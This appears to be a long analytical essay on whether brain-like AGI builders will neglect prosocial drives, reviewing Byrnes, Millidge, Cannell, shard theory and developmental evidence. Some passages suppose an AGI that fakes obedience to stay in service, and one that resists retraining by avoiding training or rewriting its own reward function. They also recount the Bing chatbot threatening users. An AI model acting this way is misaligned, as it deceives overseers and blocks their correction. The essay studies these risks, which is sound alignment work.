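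These examples suggest that Byrnes overstates how much developers will ignore the problem. He partly concedes this when he praises Silver, Sutton, LeCun and Hawkins for having proposals at all and says that most researchers in the field don't get that far. It may be more accurate to expect developers to spend a few pages of their plans on drives and assign most of their staff to the learner. That would still support the premise, because a few pages are unlikely to produce a working version of human compassion.

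### Can a learner get far without good drives?

Perhaps developers can't build the learner separately from its reward function. Without a good reward function, a learner may never explore anything useful, which is why Byrnes puts curiosity in category A, the drives needed for general intelligence.

Animals seem to need many drives of this kind. Marblestone points out that an animal rewarded only for survival and reproduction would learn too late, after it had died or failed to mate. Evolution added many intermediate rewards, such as those for play and exploration. Even a fruit fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send different training signals to different compartments of its learning centre.

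Marblestone also describes a 2012 computer model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman, which shows how one crude signal can lead to the next. The simulated infant starts with a detector for events in which one thing sets another in motion. The mover is often a hand, so the detector supplies examples for learning to recognise hands. People tend to look towards hands, so an infant that can also find faces can then learn to tell where someone is looking. Knowing where a parent is looking helps it to imitate and to understand other people. Without the first detector, the infant would have to find all of this structure unaided.

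If AGI needs many such signals, builders will have to design them alongside the learner rather than add them once it is finished. But the premise allows for this, because it includes every drive that a general learner needs. The objection defeats the premise only if the necessary drives are so numerous, or so social, that builders will have reproduced most of human nature by the time the machine works.

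Machines may also need less innate guidance than animals because they can learn from mistakes that would kill an animal. A simulated robot can fall off a cliff a million times and start again. AlphaZero mastered board games with a single reward at the end of each game, although its environment was unusually simple and it could play as many games as needed.

Learning to drive is a useful test of how much reward functions matter. Byrnes notes that a person can learn in about a week with minimal instruction, while self-driving cars have taken dozens of experts, 15 years and about $5 billion. One reader replied that new drivers already have evolved vision and movement and years of everyday experience, and that they learn on roads designed for people. The reader agreed that reward functions affect how quickly a learner improves, but doubted that they explain most of the gap. If the reader is right,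 developers might make up for mediocre innate drives by giving the learner more experience, and they would have less need to study the brain's innate drives.

### What customers pay for

Byrnes's account of incentives mentions publications, jobs and grants but leaves out customers, who mostly want products that follow instructions. The prize he describes is unlimited copies of Jeff Bezos for a dollar an hour, each of which will found and run a company when told to. A copy that founded a different company instead would be worth much less. A business that rents out such workers therefore has good reason to make them accept direction and correction, and to start doing so before the first sale.

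This is a strong reason to expect developers to work on docility early, so the premise looks weaker if it covers docile drives as well as prosocial ones. But the market rewards obedience to the customer. A landlord might pay for an AI that follows his instructions about evictions but not want one that feels sorry for his tenants. Commercial pressure could make the first AGIs quite docile but give them hardly any concern for people who aren't paying.

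At least for a while, customers also couldn't tell a docile drive from obedience that an AGI adopts to stay in service. Companies would need their own reasons to care about the difference, and a way to test for it.

Some owners will have no customers to please. A firm that uses its own AGI to trade shares would judge it by its profits, and a laboratory that uses one for research would judge it by its results. Both would still want it to follow instructions, as any employer would, but they might accept rougher obedience because its lapses would not embarrass them in public.

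### The example of language models

Developers have already built language models in something like this order. OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020 and sold access to software developers. The model had learned to continue text, so a person who typed a question might get an answer or several more questions in the same style. In early 2022 the company released InstructGPT, a version trained on examples written by people and on human ratings of its answers. It released ChatGPT, which used similar methods, to the public that November.

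Developers did build the learner first. They trained a powerful general predictor, published impressive results and sold it before they had made it reliably helpful. The later training also took much less computing, with OpenAI's figures putting the work of turning the largest GPT-3 into InstructGPT at less than 2% of the computing used in the original training. So far this matches Byrnes's forecast.

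But developers started working on obedience before they had AGI. In 2017, three years before GPT-3, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train agents from human preferences. In one experiment, a person repeatedly watched two short clips of a simulated robot and picked the better one, and about 900 such choices taught the robot to do a backflip. Some of those researchers were working on AI safety, and they had a usable method before there was a language model strong enough to need it. Byrnes expects researchers to start scrambling once AGIs are up and running, but this is a clear case of researchers starting earlier.

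Developers also had a commercial incentive to make their models helpful and well behaved. OpenAI reported that human raters preferred the answers of InstructGPT, a model with 1.3 billion parameters that had been trained to be helpful, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The chatbot that Microsoft released in its Bing search engine in February 2023 insulted and threatened some users, and within days the company limited the length of conversations. Microsoft had released the product before it was ready, but it had a strong reason to fix the faults that users could see.

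Developers also added something quite unlike human social drives. They rewarded answers that raters liked, which didn't require working out how the hypothalamus produces guilt. Language models support the narrow premise that human social drives will come last, but they count against the broader suggestion that developers will leave out everything that might make a machine cooperative. One commenter on *We need a field of Reward Function Design* adds that there is hardly a field of reward design for language models either. In the commenter's view, most of the research examines the few existing methods and doesn't try different reward functions.

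Byrnes thinks language models differ too much from brain-like AGI to test the technical part of his argument. Even if he is right, the history of language models is still evidence about how developers behave. The same companies, or similar ones, may build brain-like AGI, and they have shown that they will spend money on making AI obedient when they know how.

Developers have also run a powerful system for some time before making it docile. About a year and a half passed between the first sales of GPT-3 and the release of InstructGPT. The delay did little harm, because GPT-3 could only produce text and had no plans of its own. With a brain-like AGI, the period between building a working learner and making it docile could be dangerous, even if the developers intended to do both before selling anything.

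## Whether general intelligence needs social drives

Developers can add social drives last only if the learning system works without them. Byrnes's second premise is that it does, and his evidence comes from people with unusual social motives.

In *Two subsystems* he mentions a couple of high-functioning sociopaths he has known well. They understood people, language and science, and could carry out elaborate plans. He thinks anyone would call an AI with those abilities an AGI. He also cites autistic people, people with schizophrenia, and a patient known as SM who has no working amygdala. He argues that all of these people have general intelligence, although their social drives differ from most people's and from each other's. He finds it very hard to believe that any aspect of the social instincts is essential to general intelligence. He even wonders whether typical social instincts help,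 since he guesses that people who have them are slightly underrepresented among the greatest scientists.

The ideal evidence that general intelligence doesn't need social drives would be an intelligent person with none, but Byrnes doesn't claim that such a person exists. He suspects that everyone has much the same social circuitry with different settings, some so low that a drive is effectively absent. If each group lacks a different drive, none of those drives is essential on its own, but intelligence might still need at least some of them.

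### Psychopathy

Psychologists treat psychopathy as a cluster of traits that people have to varying degrees. Factor 1 covers interpersonal traits, such as superficial charm and grandiosity, and affective traits, such as callousness and lack of remorse. Factor 2 covers impulsive and antisocial behaviour.

*Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, antisocial personality disorder, & conduct problems* (Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues, 2019) combined 94 studies of 46,784 people, though some of the studies measured related disorders instead of psychopathy. The correlation between psychopathy and IQ was −0.07, so someone one standard deviation above average in psychopathy would score about one IQ point below average. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* (Michels, 2021) reports a similar correlation, −0.075, from 34,253 people.

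The total psychopathy score is a poor test of the premise because recklessness can raise it. The affective side is closer to what Byrnes means by weak prosocial drives, and Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues found that it had a correlation of −0.16 with IQ. The interpersonal side had a correlation of +0.14, which helps explain why Factor 1 as a whole showed no relation with IQ. *Facets of Psychopathy, Intelligence, and Aggressive Antisocial Behaviors in Young Violent Offenders* reports a similar pattern, with a weak negative correlation for the affective side alone.

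Callous people score slightly lower on IQ tests on average, by about two and a half points for each standard deviation of callousness. That still leaves plenty of callous people with high IQs, and Byrnes's argument requires only that some exist.

Michels also reports a result that fits his conclusion less well. When he pooled the raw data from seven studies, covering 966 people, he found a correlation of −0.32 between psychopathy and IQ, although the separate samples mostly showed about −0.1. Pooling samples that differ in both average psychopathy and average IQ can produce a stronger correlation than any of them shows alone, and Michels considers the full meta-analysis more credible.

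IQ tests also miss part of what AGI means here, since they take an hour or two and an AGI would have to carry out long projects. The standard psychopathy checklist includes a lack of long-term goals, and Michels found no convincing evidence that manipulative people get ahead. Both points may reflect impulsiveness more than coldness, but the IQ figures don't prove that callous people do just as well at everything.

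### Autism

Autistic people are a weaker example for this premise, because autism is not a lack of concern for others. Working out what someone feels is a different ability from being moved by it. Isabel Dziobek and colleagues (2008) showed photographs of people in emotional situations to 17 adults with Asperger syndrome and 18 other adults. Those with Asperger syndrome had more trouble identifying the feelings but reported responding just as strongly to them. The study was small, and autistic people vary widely in both abilities, as they do in IQ.

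Difficulties between autistic and non-autistic people can also come from both sides. Catherine Crompton and colleagues (2025) had 311 adults pass information from person to person in chains that were all autistic, all non-autistic or mixed. They found no significant difference between the three types of chain in how well the information was passed on. Autistic people in this study were able to learn from others and teach them.

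Autism therefore shows that general intelligence is compatible with more than one way of relating to people, but not that it is compatible with indifference to them. In a more relevant anecdote, Byrnes reports that two autistic people independently told him that learning to understand others felt like learning how car engines work. He says both were excellent at understanding people. If their description is accurate, a general learner can learn to understand people without special machinery for it. The anecdote doesn't show whether the two cared about the people they had learned to understand.

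### Patient SM

SM has a rare genetic condition, Urbach–Wiethe disease, that destroyed the amygdala on both sides of her brain. In *The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear*, Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues (2011) report that her IQ, memory and language are in the normal range. When they took her to a pet shop, she held a snake for over three minutes and asked 15 times to touch a larger, more dangerous one. She led a group of strangers through a haunted house and startled an actor by poking him in the head.

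Byrnes writes that SM more or less lacks negative social emotions. The study partly supports this. A handheld computer prompted her 156 times over three months to rate 50 emotion words, and she consistently gave the lowest rating to only six: afraid, scared, fearful, nervous, guilty and ashamed. But she reported other emotions, including anger and sadness, and Feinstein and colleagues call it "simply false" to say she is emotionless.

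She also seems to care about people. *Empathy motivation is preserved following amygdala damage* describes her as having profound concern for others and a history of extreme altruism, such as giving away her only winter coat. But *The Amygdala and Politics*, a review, cites patients with damage to one part of the amygdala who were less generous than healthy people, particularly towards those they were less close to. Cardinale, Reber and colleagues (2021), in *Bilateral amygdala damage linked to impaired ability to predict others' fear*, found that patients were worse at predicting what would frighten someone but still made normal moral judgements about causing fear.

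SM therefore shows that a person can be intelligent with little fear, guilt or shame, but she is not an example of intelligence without prosocial drives. Her steering subsystem may be much like anyone else's. Byrnes places the amygdala in the learning subsystem, and Feinstein and colleagues point out that the fear circuits in her hypothalamus and brainstem are intact. The damage to her amygdala cuts those circuits off from what she sees and hears.

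Her case also can't show what would happen to a mind that lacked the same emotions from the start. Science News reports that Urbach–Wiethe disease destroyed her amygdala in late childhood, by which time she would have learned to speak and absorbed much of her culture. *Prefrontal cortex interactions with the amygdala in primates*, another review, reports that people with the disease are profoundly impaired in learning from social information, a kind of learning children depend on.

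### Learning from other people

Much of human ability depends on knowledge that no individual could rediscover. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2016), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives the example of bitter cassava, a root containing compounds that release cyanide. People in parts of the Amazon remove these compounds through a process that takes days. A cook who skipped some of the steps might notice nothing wrong for years, so a child has to copy the whole procedure on trust.

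This leads to a serious objection to the premise, that a learning system without social drives might not become generally intelligent. A child who wants to please her mother has a reason to watch, copy and remember. A mind with no wish for anyone's company or approval might ignore its teachers, or skip any step whose purpose it couldn't see. Even with an excellent learning algorithm, it might end up knowing little more than it could find out alone. On this view, sociopaths and patients like SM are intelligent because they had enough social motivation in childhood to learn what others knew.

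Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) proposed a version of this idea, the cultural intelligence hypothesis. They suggested that humans evolved specialised social skills for learning from their group, and that these skills, more than greater general intelligence, set young children apart from apes. To test this, they gave the same 16 tasks to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Some tasks were physical and involved space, quantities and causes, such as tracking a hidden reward or choosing the right tool. Others were social and involved copying a solution, communicating and working out what someone was trying to do.

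| Group | Physical tasks correct | Social tasks correct |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 68% | 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 68% | 33–36% |
| Orangutans | 59% | 33–36% |

The children were no better than the chimpanzees at the physical tasks but about twice as good at the social ones. The hypothesis predicts this because children of that age have the skills for learning from others but have not yet had time to learn much.

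Critics questioned whether the comparison was fair. Frans de Waal and colleagues (2008) objected that the experimenters were human, so only the children were learning from their own species. The children also had a parent with them. David Leavens, Kim Bard and William Hopkins later argued that comparisons of this kind mix up the effects of species and upbringing, since the children had lived in human homes and the apes had not.

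Jamie Russell and colleagues (2011) tested the effect of upbringing by comparing apes raised in ordinary zoo or laboratory conditions with a few apes raised in close communication with people. The second group did better, especially at communication, and its scores resembled those of the children in the earlier study. This weakens the claim that apes lack the necessary skills, but it is compatible with the broader claim that minds become more capable by learning from others, and may even strengthen it.

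The bigger problem for the argument about AGI is that the tasks measured skills rather than motives. A child who copies a solution may like the experimenter or may just want what is in the tube. Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten (2005) came closer to measuring motives with a puzzle box. When the box was transparent, chimpanzees tended to skip the steps that visibly did nothing, while children aged three and four copied them anyway. Perhaps the children wanted to do things the adult's way, but they may equally have assumed that an adult wouldn't bother with a useless step. A machine could make that assumption without caring what the adult thought of it.

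### Paying attention without caring

Byrnes could reply that the drive to attend to people, which he already lists in category A, would be enough. Carolyn Goren and colleagues (1975) found early evidence of such a drive in babies. They moved simple drawings in front of 40 newborns with a median age of nine minutes, and the babies turned their heads and eyes further to follow a face than a scrambled version of it. John Morton and Mark Johnson (1991), whom Byrnes cites, explained such results by proposing that a crude inborn detector directs the baby's gaze at faces, and that the cortex learns from these many examples to recognise particular people.

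Paying attention to people would give a learner most of what it needs to learn their culture. To predict what people will do, the learner has to model what they want and believe, but caring about them would not necessarily make its predictions more accurate.

Sharing other people's feelings could still speed up learning. A girl who sees her brother burn his hand on a stove may wince, and that discomfort might teach her to avoid the stove almost as well as a burn would. An agent that felt nothing for the brother wouldn't get that signal. But if it had a model of the world and an aversion to damage, it could work out that the stove would burn it too.

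Avishkar Bhoopchand and colleagues at DeepMind (2023) built a simple version of a learner that attends to others without caring about them. They trained agents in a simulated 3D world, rewarding them for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. The order changed from one world to the next, and the quickest way to find it was to follow an expert who already knew it. The agents learned to do this and kept to the correct order after the expert had left. Training them to predict where other players were also helped, and it biased them towards attending to those players. No part of the reward depended on how the expert fared or what it thought of the agents.

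Remembering the order of a few spheres is much simpler than learning to process cassava. Large language models learn a far wider range of things, and nothing in their pretraining rewards company or approval. Whatever else they pick up from human writing, they show that a machine can acquire much of what people know without seeking people's affection.

The reply is less convincing for knowledge that nobody has written down. A skilled carpenter chooses whom to teach, and may lose patience with an apprentice who takes no interest in her. An AGI could be pleasant to her for as long as the lessons were useful, but it would first have to discover that being pleasant makes her more willing to teach.

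Attention and affection are hard to separate in human development because they seem to grow together. Rachael Bedford and colleagues (2015) measured how long 213 five-week-old babies followed a face compared with a red ball. Those with a weaker preference for the face tended to show more callous and unemotional traits at two and a half. Researchers could separate attention from affection in machines by training two agents that were identical except for their rewards. One would be rewarded for attending to people, and the other would also be rewarded for gaining their approval. If both learned equally well from a varied group of teachers, including some who had to be won over, attention would be enough. If the first agent stalled at tasks that required trust or cooperation, and more training didn't help, the cultural objection would be a serious one. However, the result would show that the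 agent needed to want approval, not that it needed to be kind.

### Curiosity rewards

Curiosity is the clearest example of a drive that a learner may need but that doesn't involve caring about anyone. The standard demonstration uses the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which a player has to climb ladders, avoid a skull and fetch a key before earning any points. DeepMind's 2015 program, famous for mastering Atari games, scored zero on it.

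Yuri Burda and colleagues (2018) at OpenAI gave an agent a bonus for seeing unfamiliar screens. They set up a neural network with random weights, f, which turned each screen into a list of numbers and never changed. A second network, g, learned to predict those numbers. For a screen x the bonus was the squared prediction error,

bonus(x) = ‖g(x) − f(x)‖².

The bonus was close to zero on a screen the agent had seen a thousand times, because g had been trained to give the right answer there. In a new room g's output was far off and the bonus was large, so the agent learned to look for new rooms. The agent averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for the same learning method without the bonus and about 4,750 for an average human player. Other methods have since scored far higher.

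The bonus didn't work in Pitfall!, another game with rare points, where the agent averaged −3. Curiosity can also distract an agent. If it is rewarded for failing to predict the next picture, it can end up staring at a television that shows random static, because static never becomes predictable. Burda and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by having the second network predict a fixed function of the current screen.

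Problems like this support Byrnes's suspicion that curiosity alone would not be enough. But neither curiosity nor attention to people, his two main candidates for category A, requires a prosocial drive.

### Whether human kindness is innate

All of this assumes that people have innate prosocial drives. If children learned kindness entirely from experience, it would not belong in category B, and leaving it out of a reward function would matter less.

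The best-known evidence that moral preferences appear early comes from Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom (2007). Babies watched a wooden character with eyes try to climb a hill. A helper pushed it up from below, and a hinderer pushed it back down. The experimenters then offered the babies the helper and the hinderer and recorded which one they reached for. Fourteen of the 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds chose the helper.

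Those groups were very small, and later attempts to repeat the result had mixed success. ManyBabies, an international collaboration that repeats infant studies across laboratories, then ran a much larger test, reported by Kelsey Lucca and colleagues (2025). They tested 1,018 babies in 37 laboratories and analyzed data from 567, aged 5.5 to 10.5 months. In the social version, 49% of the babies chose the helper, about what chance would produce. The researchers concluded that the preference is weaker than the first study suggested, develops later, or doesn't exist. Hamlin took part in the project, so the result is hard to blame on inexperience with the experiment.

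Alessandra Geraci and colleagues (2025), again including Hamlin, found contrary evidence in a newer study of 90 newborns who were about five days old. The babies looked longer at scenes of one shape helping another than at scenes of one hindering another, and they showed no such preference in control scenes without the social interaction. They had had very little time to learn about helping, but newborns see poorly, and a longer look could reflect something about the movement that the controls didn't rule out. The result needs a replication on the scale of the ManyBabies project before it can count as strong evidence.

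Even a secure finding that babies prefer to watch helpers would not show that they want to help. Twin studies bear more directly on concern for others. Essi Viding and colleagues (2005) used teachers' ratings of 3,687 pairs of seven-year-old twins and estimated that genes accounted for about two-thirds of the difference between the most callous and unemotional children and the rest. Genes clearly influence how much children care, but they could do so through a dedicated drive or through cruder signals such as fearfulness or interest in faces. If kindness develops from a few such signals, builders would have less to copy, and a machine with a well-chosen set of category A drives might be closer to human concern than Byrnes expects.

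## Whether concern for others would arise without a built-in drive

Byrnes's third premise is that a machine with no social drives would not come to care about people in some other way. Several writers have suggested ways it might. The machine could extend its feelings about itself to others, or develop kindness through experience from a few crude rewards. It might also learn that being kind benefits it, or become good through reasoning. One of these routes would refute the premise only if it led the machine to care about people's welfare as an end in itself, and to keep caring.

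### Feelings that spread by resemblance

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who has also worked in neuroscience, makes the most direct case against the premise in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023). Like Byrnes, he thinks the cortex learns from scratch and is trained by a small set of inborn rewards. But he thinks this produces some empathy even if all the rewards are selfish.

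No agent can try every situation, so it has to guess the value of unfamiliar ones from familiar ones. Millidge calls the part that does this a learnt reward model, which plays much the same role as the value function. Its input is the agent's internal description of a situation, which in a brain is a pattern of active neurons, and it gives similar patterns similar values. Suppose a boy traps his finger in a car door. The pattern for fingers, doors and pain then gets a strongly negative value. When he sees his sister trap hers, much of the same pattern becomes active, so his value function gives her accident a negative value too, although it doesn't hurt him.

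The boy could avoid this only by having one set of concepts for himself and another for everyone else. Millidge thinks that would be wasteful, because the boy would need about twice the storage and experience. A learner that compresses its experience well will use one concept of a trapped finger for both children.

The theory predicts more empathy for those who resemble the observer, and Millidge says people empathise more with their own group and with species closely related to ours. It also predicts some empathy in nearly all mammals. He cites rats that become more sensitive to pain after watching another rat receive shocks, and rats that stop pulling a lever for food if pulling it shocks a neighbouring rat.

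An evolved drive would explain these findings just as well, since natural selection also favours helping relatives and companions. Solitary species would be a better test, because they have the same kind of brain but less reason to help each other. One commenter claims that territorial mammals show no general empathy, which would count against Millidge's argument, but cites no study.

People's reactions to others' feelings also don't always match those feelings. Another commenter describes coming from behind to win a strategy game, picturing the opponent's dismay and chuckling. If feelings simply spread by resemblance, the thought of someone's dismay should be unpleasant. Millidge suggests that the brain checks whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and then turns the signal into sympathy or malicious pleasure. This would be extra machinery that a newly built AGI might not have.

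How much of this would carry over to an AGI depends on how similar its representations of human experiences are to those of its own. Millidge expects training on human writing to make them more similar. But an AGI might run on machines throughout a data centre and have spare copies of itself, in which case nothing in its experience would be much like breaking a leg.

### How quickly the feeling fades

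Byrnes disputed this in the comments on Millidge's post and later wrote a full reply, *Against empathy-by-default* (2024). His main example is tofu and feta, which look alike and can both be picked up with a fork. A child who loves tofu might like the look of her first piece of feta, but she will learn from her first bite whether she likes it. Adults who like feta don't like it because they like tofu.

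Byrnes says the same happens when someone watches her friend Ahmed eat tofu. She tastes nothing and stays hungry. If her value function predicted a reward because the scene resembled her own lunch, the prediction was wrong, and the learning process corrects it. She can easily tell the two situations apart because she needs to know when to chew.

An invented example shows how the correction adds up. Suppose an agent's own pain has a value of −1, and by resemblance another person's pain starts at −0.8. Seeing that person in pain costs the agent nothing, so the actual reward is 0. If each exposure removes a tenth of the error, the update is

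V ← V + 0.1 × (0 − V),

and after n exposures the value is −0.8 × 0.9ⁿ.

| Times the agent has seen someone else in pain | Value of the other person's pain |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.80 |
| 5 | −0.47 |
| 10 | −0.28 |
| 20 | −0.10 |
| 50 | −0.004 |

With a correction of a hundredth instead of a tenth, the value would take roughly 200 exposures to reach −0.1, but it would still approach zero. Byrnes thinks this kind of spillover wouldn't last five minutes in people.

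He accepts that the shared concepts last. The girl keeps using one idea of tofu for her own meals and Ahmed's, because she needs it to understand what he is doing, but she loses the mistaken sense that his meal is a treat for her. An agent could therefore become very good at simulating other people while caring nothing for them. Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues (2024) designed an agent that infers what another player wants by comparison with its own values, so that the other player's attraction to red balls corresponds to its own attraction to green ones. Knowing this gives the agent no reason to hand over any red balls.

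A reader objected that imagining someone's pain is unpleasant in itself. Byrnes replied that a brain can also keep track of why something was unpleasant. A sociopath who sees someone punched might briefly think of being punched, notice that nobody is about to hit him, and carry on. Byrnes doubts that such brief discomfort could explain human empathy, which leads some people to submit to torture.

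In his replies, Millidge concedes that people become desensitised to things they see often. When commenters argued that strong training would eliminate the effect, he said it probably would. He now mainly hopes that the effect could give designers a starting signal to strengthen deliberately, and he expects strengthening it to be most of the work.

But adults still care about their friends' pain after decades of seeing it without being hurt themselves. Either something stops them from unlearning the feeling or something keeps renewing it, and Byrnes thinks evolution supplied that mechanism.

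### Why resemblance must reach the reward

In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes uses the example of a spider to explain how a feeling could be renewed. Genes can build a crude detector for a large spider in view and connect it to a negative reward, but they can't build one for having good reason to believe that a spider is behind the sofa. The brain can link the two situations only through the many concepts they share.

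Suppose the resemblance affects only the value function, which learns from rewards. A man sees a spider, feels alarmed and shuts his eyes. The detector stops firing, so the negative reward stops too. The thought of the hidden spider still seems bad for a while because of its associations, but no negative reward follows it. After enough repetitions, the same decay as in the table teaches him to treat unseen spiders as harmless, even though one could bite him.

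If a learned predictor helps determine the reward, it can detect that the hidden spider resembles a visible one and make the steering subsystem send a real negative reward. The value function then has no error to correct. If the thought of another person's pain brought an actual reward of −0.6 each time, the thought's value would settle at −0.6, however often the agent had it. Byrnes thinks sympathy works like this, which would explain why people can be upset by bad news about a friend in another country.

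The explanation leaves part of the problem unsolved, because the predictor is also learned and might unlearn its alarm if it were corrected every time no spider appeared. In his exchange with Millidge, Byrnes suggested that the brain detects when it is simulating someone else's feelings and then withholds the correction, though he didn't know how. Any such mechanism would count as a built-in social drive or part of one.

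Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man tested something close to this distinction in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025). They trained simulated agents whose only reward came from keeping their own internal state, such as their energy level, within a healthy range. In one version, an agent could observe its partner's state throughout training. In a second, the partner's distress also disturbed the agent's own internal state. The agents learned to help only in the second version.

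These were small agents in very simple worlds, and the experimenters put in the connection by hand, so the result doesn't rule out a connection forming by accident in a larger system. But the result is what Byrnes would predict, and it counts against the idea that a selfish learner will start helping once it can see that someone needs help.

Developers might also create such a connection without meaning to. They already train separate neural networks to produce rewards, because they can't write a formula for everything they want. For example, a household robot's reward might come from a network trained on pictures of damage to the robot. If that network also reacted to a picture of a child's broken arm, the robot would receive a real punishment for injuries to children, and nothing would cause its value function to unlearn the connection. Byrnes's tofu example doesn't cover this case. The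 connection would still be a lucky accident, though, and the same network might not react to a child with a fever.

### What Cannell would still build in

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, thinks Byrnes credits people with too many innate drives. In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022), he proposes raising brain-like agents in simulated worlds, and he explains much of human behaviour by a general drive that researchers call empowerment. Roughly, an agent is empowered if its choices make a big difference to what happens next. In symbols, the empowerment of an agent in state s is

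E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s),

where A is its action, S′ is the state that follows, and I is the mutual information between them, meaning how much one reveals about the other. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. If every action has a certain result, the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. An agent in a hall that must leave by one of four doors into different rooms has 2 bits of empowerment. If somebody locks two of the doors, it has 1 bit.

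An agent with this drive would look for money, skills and allies because they give it more options. Cannell thinks that curiosity, ambition and even the pursuit of status develop from such general drives as a child learns how the world works, but Byrnes thinks the drive for status is partly innate.

Cannell expects general intelligence to bring knowledge of other people's values, because an agent needs that knowledge to predict their behavior, but he doesn't claim that it also brings human kindness. He calls empowerment by itself "obviously unaligned and unsafe", because an agent with no other drive would pile up resources endlessly.

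Cannell thinks designers must still build the link from that knowledge to the agent's own utility function, the standard by which it ranks outcomes. They must also set how much each person's wishes count, and make altruism replace the selfish drive that powered the agent's early learning as the agent matures. He admits this transition could be tricky to balance.

The link is hard to build because, as Byrnes says, nobody knows in advance where in the network a learned concept will end up. Cannell guesses that evolution solved this with "correlation-guided proxy matching", in which an older part of the brain contains a crude inborn detector and the cortex separately learns a much better version of the same concept. Because the two tend to be active at the same time, the brain can find the learned version and connect it to the inborn reaction. For example, a circuit that responds to the sound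 of crying might become connected to a child's growing understanding of grief, and later respond to a sad letter.

In *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, Byrnes writes that he agrees with much of this plan. He guesses that Cannell expects human social instincts to consist of about five inborn reactions, while Byrnes expects about 30. Even Cannell's simpler account includes substantial built-in support for concern for others. In a reply included in the post, he says that most of the inborn complexity needed to attach reactions to learned concepts is divided about equally between sexual attraction and the instincts that support altruism.

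Cannell therefore supports the third premise. If he is right that the machinery is simple, copying it would take less work and Byrnes's last premise would be weaker, but a machine without that machinery would still be selfish.

*The Contingencies of Physical Embodiment Allow for Open-Endedness and Care* (2025) presents a more hopeful view of empowerment, suggesting that maximising it could enable agents with physical bodies to care for themselves and others as a matter of intrinsic drives. An agent in a vulnerable body would have reasons to want healthy companions. But empowerment as defined above counts only the agent's own options. A jailer, for example, has a great deal of influence over what his prisoner does next, and would lose some of it by opening the door. For empowerment to lead to care, the agent would have to value other people's options too, which Cannell says designers must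 build in.

### Shard theory and self-protecting values

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's *The shard theory of human values* (2022) also assumes that the brain learns mostly from scratch, guided by crude inborn rewards. Pope and Turner differ from Byrnes mainly in how they describe what this learning produces.

In one of their examples, the reward from drinking juice strengthens whatever thoughts and movements led a baby to it, such as reaching for a pouch in view. After this happens many times, the baby has what they call a shard of value, a set of learned tendencies that becomes active when juice seems available and pushes the baby towards plans for getting it. They describe an adult's many shards as competing and bargaining over what to do. In this account, reward shapes what a person wants without necessarily making the person want reward itself.

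A machine could then end up valuing something its reward function doesn't directly reward. For instance, if an AGI were rewarded for revenue while running a clinic early in its training, and the reward usually came just after it had made a patient better, the tendencies that grew stronger might include some concerned with patients. An AGI with different rewards would form different shards, and Pope and Turner don't claim that kindness would appear regardless of the rewards. Their theory allows the crude inborn rewards to include some social ones, such as a small reward for seeing a smile.

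Byrnes's reply to Millidge applies here too. As long as the clinic's AGI keeps learning from revenue, it will discover cases in which the best option for patients' health doesn't bring in the most revenue, such as a cheap cure for a condition that would otherwise need expensive treatment every month. Each case shifts its values slightly toward revenue, the reward it is trained on.

The pull would weaken if learning slowed down. In the example with the table, suppose the correction were a tenth at the first exposure, a twentieth at the second, and kept halving after that. The value of another person's pain would then stop fading near −0.65. Today's language models mostly stop updating their weights once training ends, so whatever values they have at that point can persist. Byrnes has considered switching off an AGI's value learning after a set time, because too much training on a flawed reward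 is also dangerous. He thinks the simplest version is too crude, and hasn't found a good way to decide which values to freeze.

Learning systems may also be slow to correct mistakes that do little harm. Byrnes says he still cringes when he sees someone punched in the stomach. He suggests that if a movement in the corner of the eye has a 2% chance of coming before a blow, it is worth tensing one's muscles every time, so the brain shouldn't learn much from the false alarms. Spillover can last in a reflex like this one. But a selfish learner loses much more by giving up food to spare a stranger, so a stronger correction should follow.

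His reply is weakest when an agent understands what is happening to it and objects. *Reward Function Design* itself gives the example of the many people who refuse to try an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicts. Their reward function would give the drug a high reward if they took it, but they decide according to their present values. Some people with an alcohol problem even take disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, bringing their rewards into line with their values.

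An AGI that already cared about people might do something similar. It could foresee that further training would make it callous, and avoid that training or change its own reward function. Its value function would then never receive the corrections that Byrnes's argument depends on.

However, the AGI would have to act early. If it became clever enough to protect its values only after 20 exposures, −0.10 of the original −0.8 would be left to protect, and a competing desire for revenue might lead it to welcome the change. People take decades to grow up and still care about each other, but they probably have social drives that keep renewing the feeling.

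An agent can also protect its distaste for suffering without helping anyone. One of Millidge's commenters expects that watching how burgers are made would put them off eating them, but they like burgers, so they don't look. Looking away doesn't help the cow, but it preserves the aversion because the agent avoids the experiences that would wear it down. A machine that learned to manage its discomfort this way might keep its concern for people indefinitely but seldom act on it.

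### Cooperation that pays

Kindness often benefits even a selfish agent. One commenter on *Against empathy-by-default* argues that being nice to people brings good results in almost every environment, so a learner will come to value it, and that this habit is empathy. Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, makes a more careful argument in the same discussion. He says that where laws work well, most people find that theft and violence don't benefit them. Over time they come to see such acts as wrong, so they don't start stealing when no police are watching. Barnett suspects that they adopt the moral view because others trust someone who thinks theft is wrong more than someone who thinks it is unprofitable.

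If machines did the same, an AGI that lived under good laws might acquire principles that outlasted the laws. Byrnes doubts it, because people drop most useful habits as soon as they stop being useful. He had good reason not to drive as a child, but he began without a second thought once he was old enough. Using a bookmark is usually a good idea, but nobody thinks it immoral not to. He believes people treat some rules as moral because they have an innate drive to follow the norms of those they admire. Barnett replied that people probably internalise the rules they are taught in moral terms. But a learner must be disposed to take moral teaching to heart, and Byrnes thinks the innate drive supplies that disposition.

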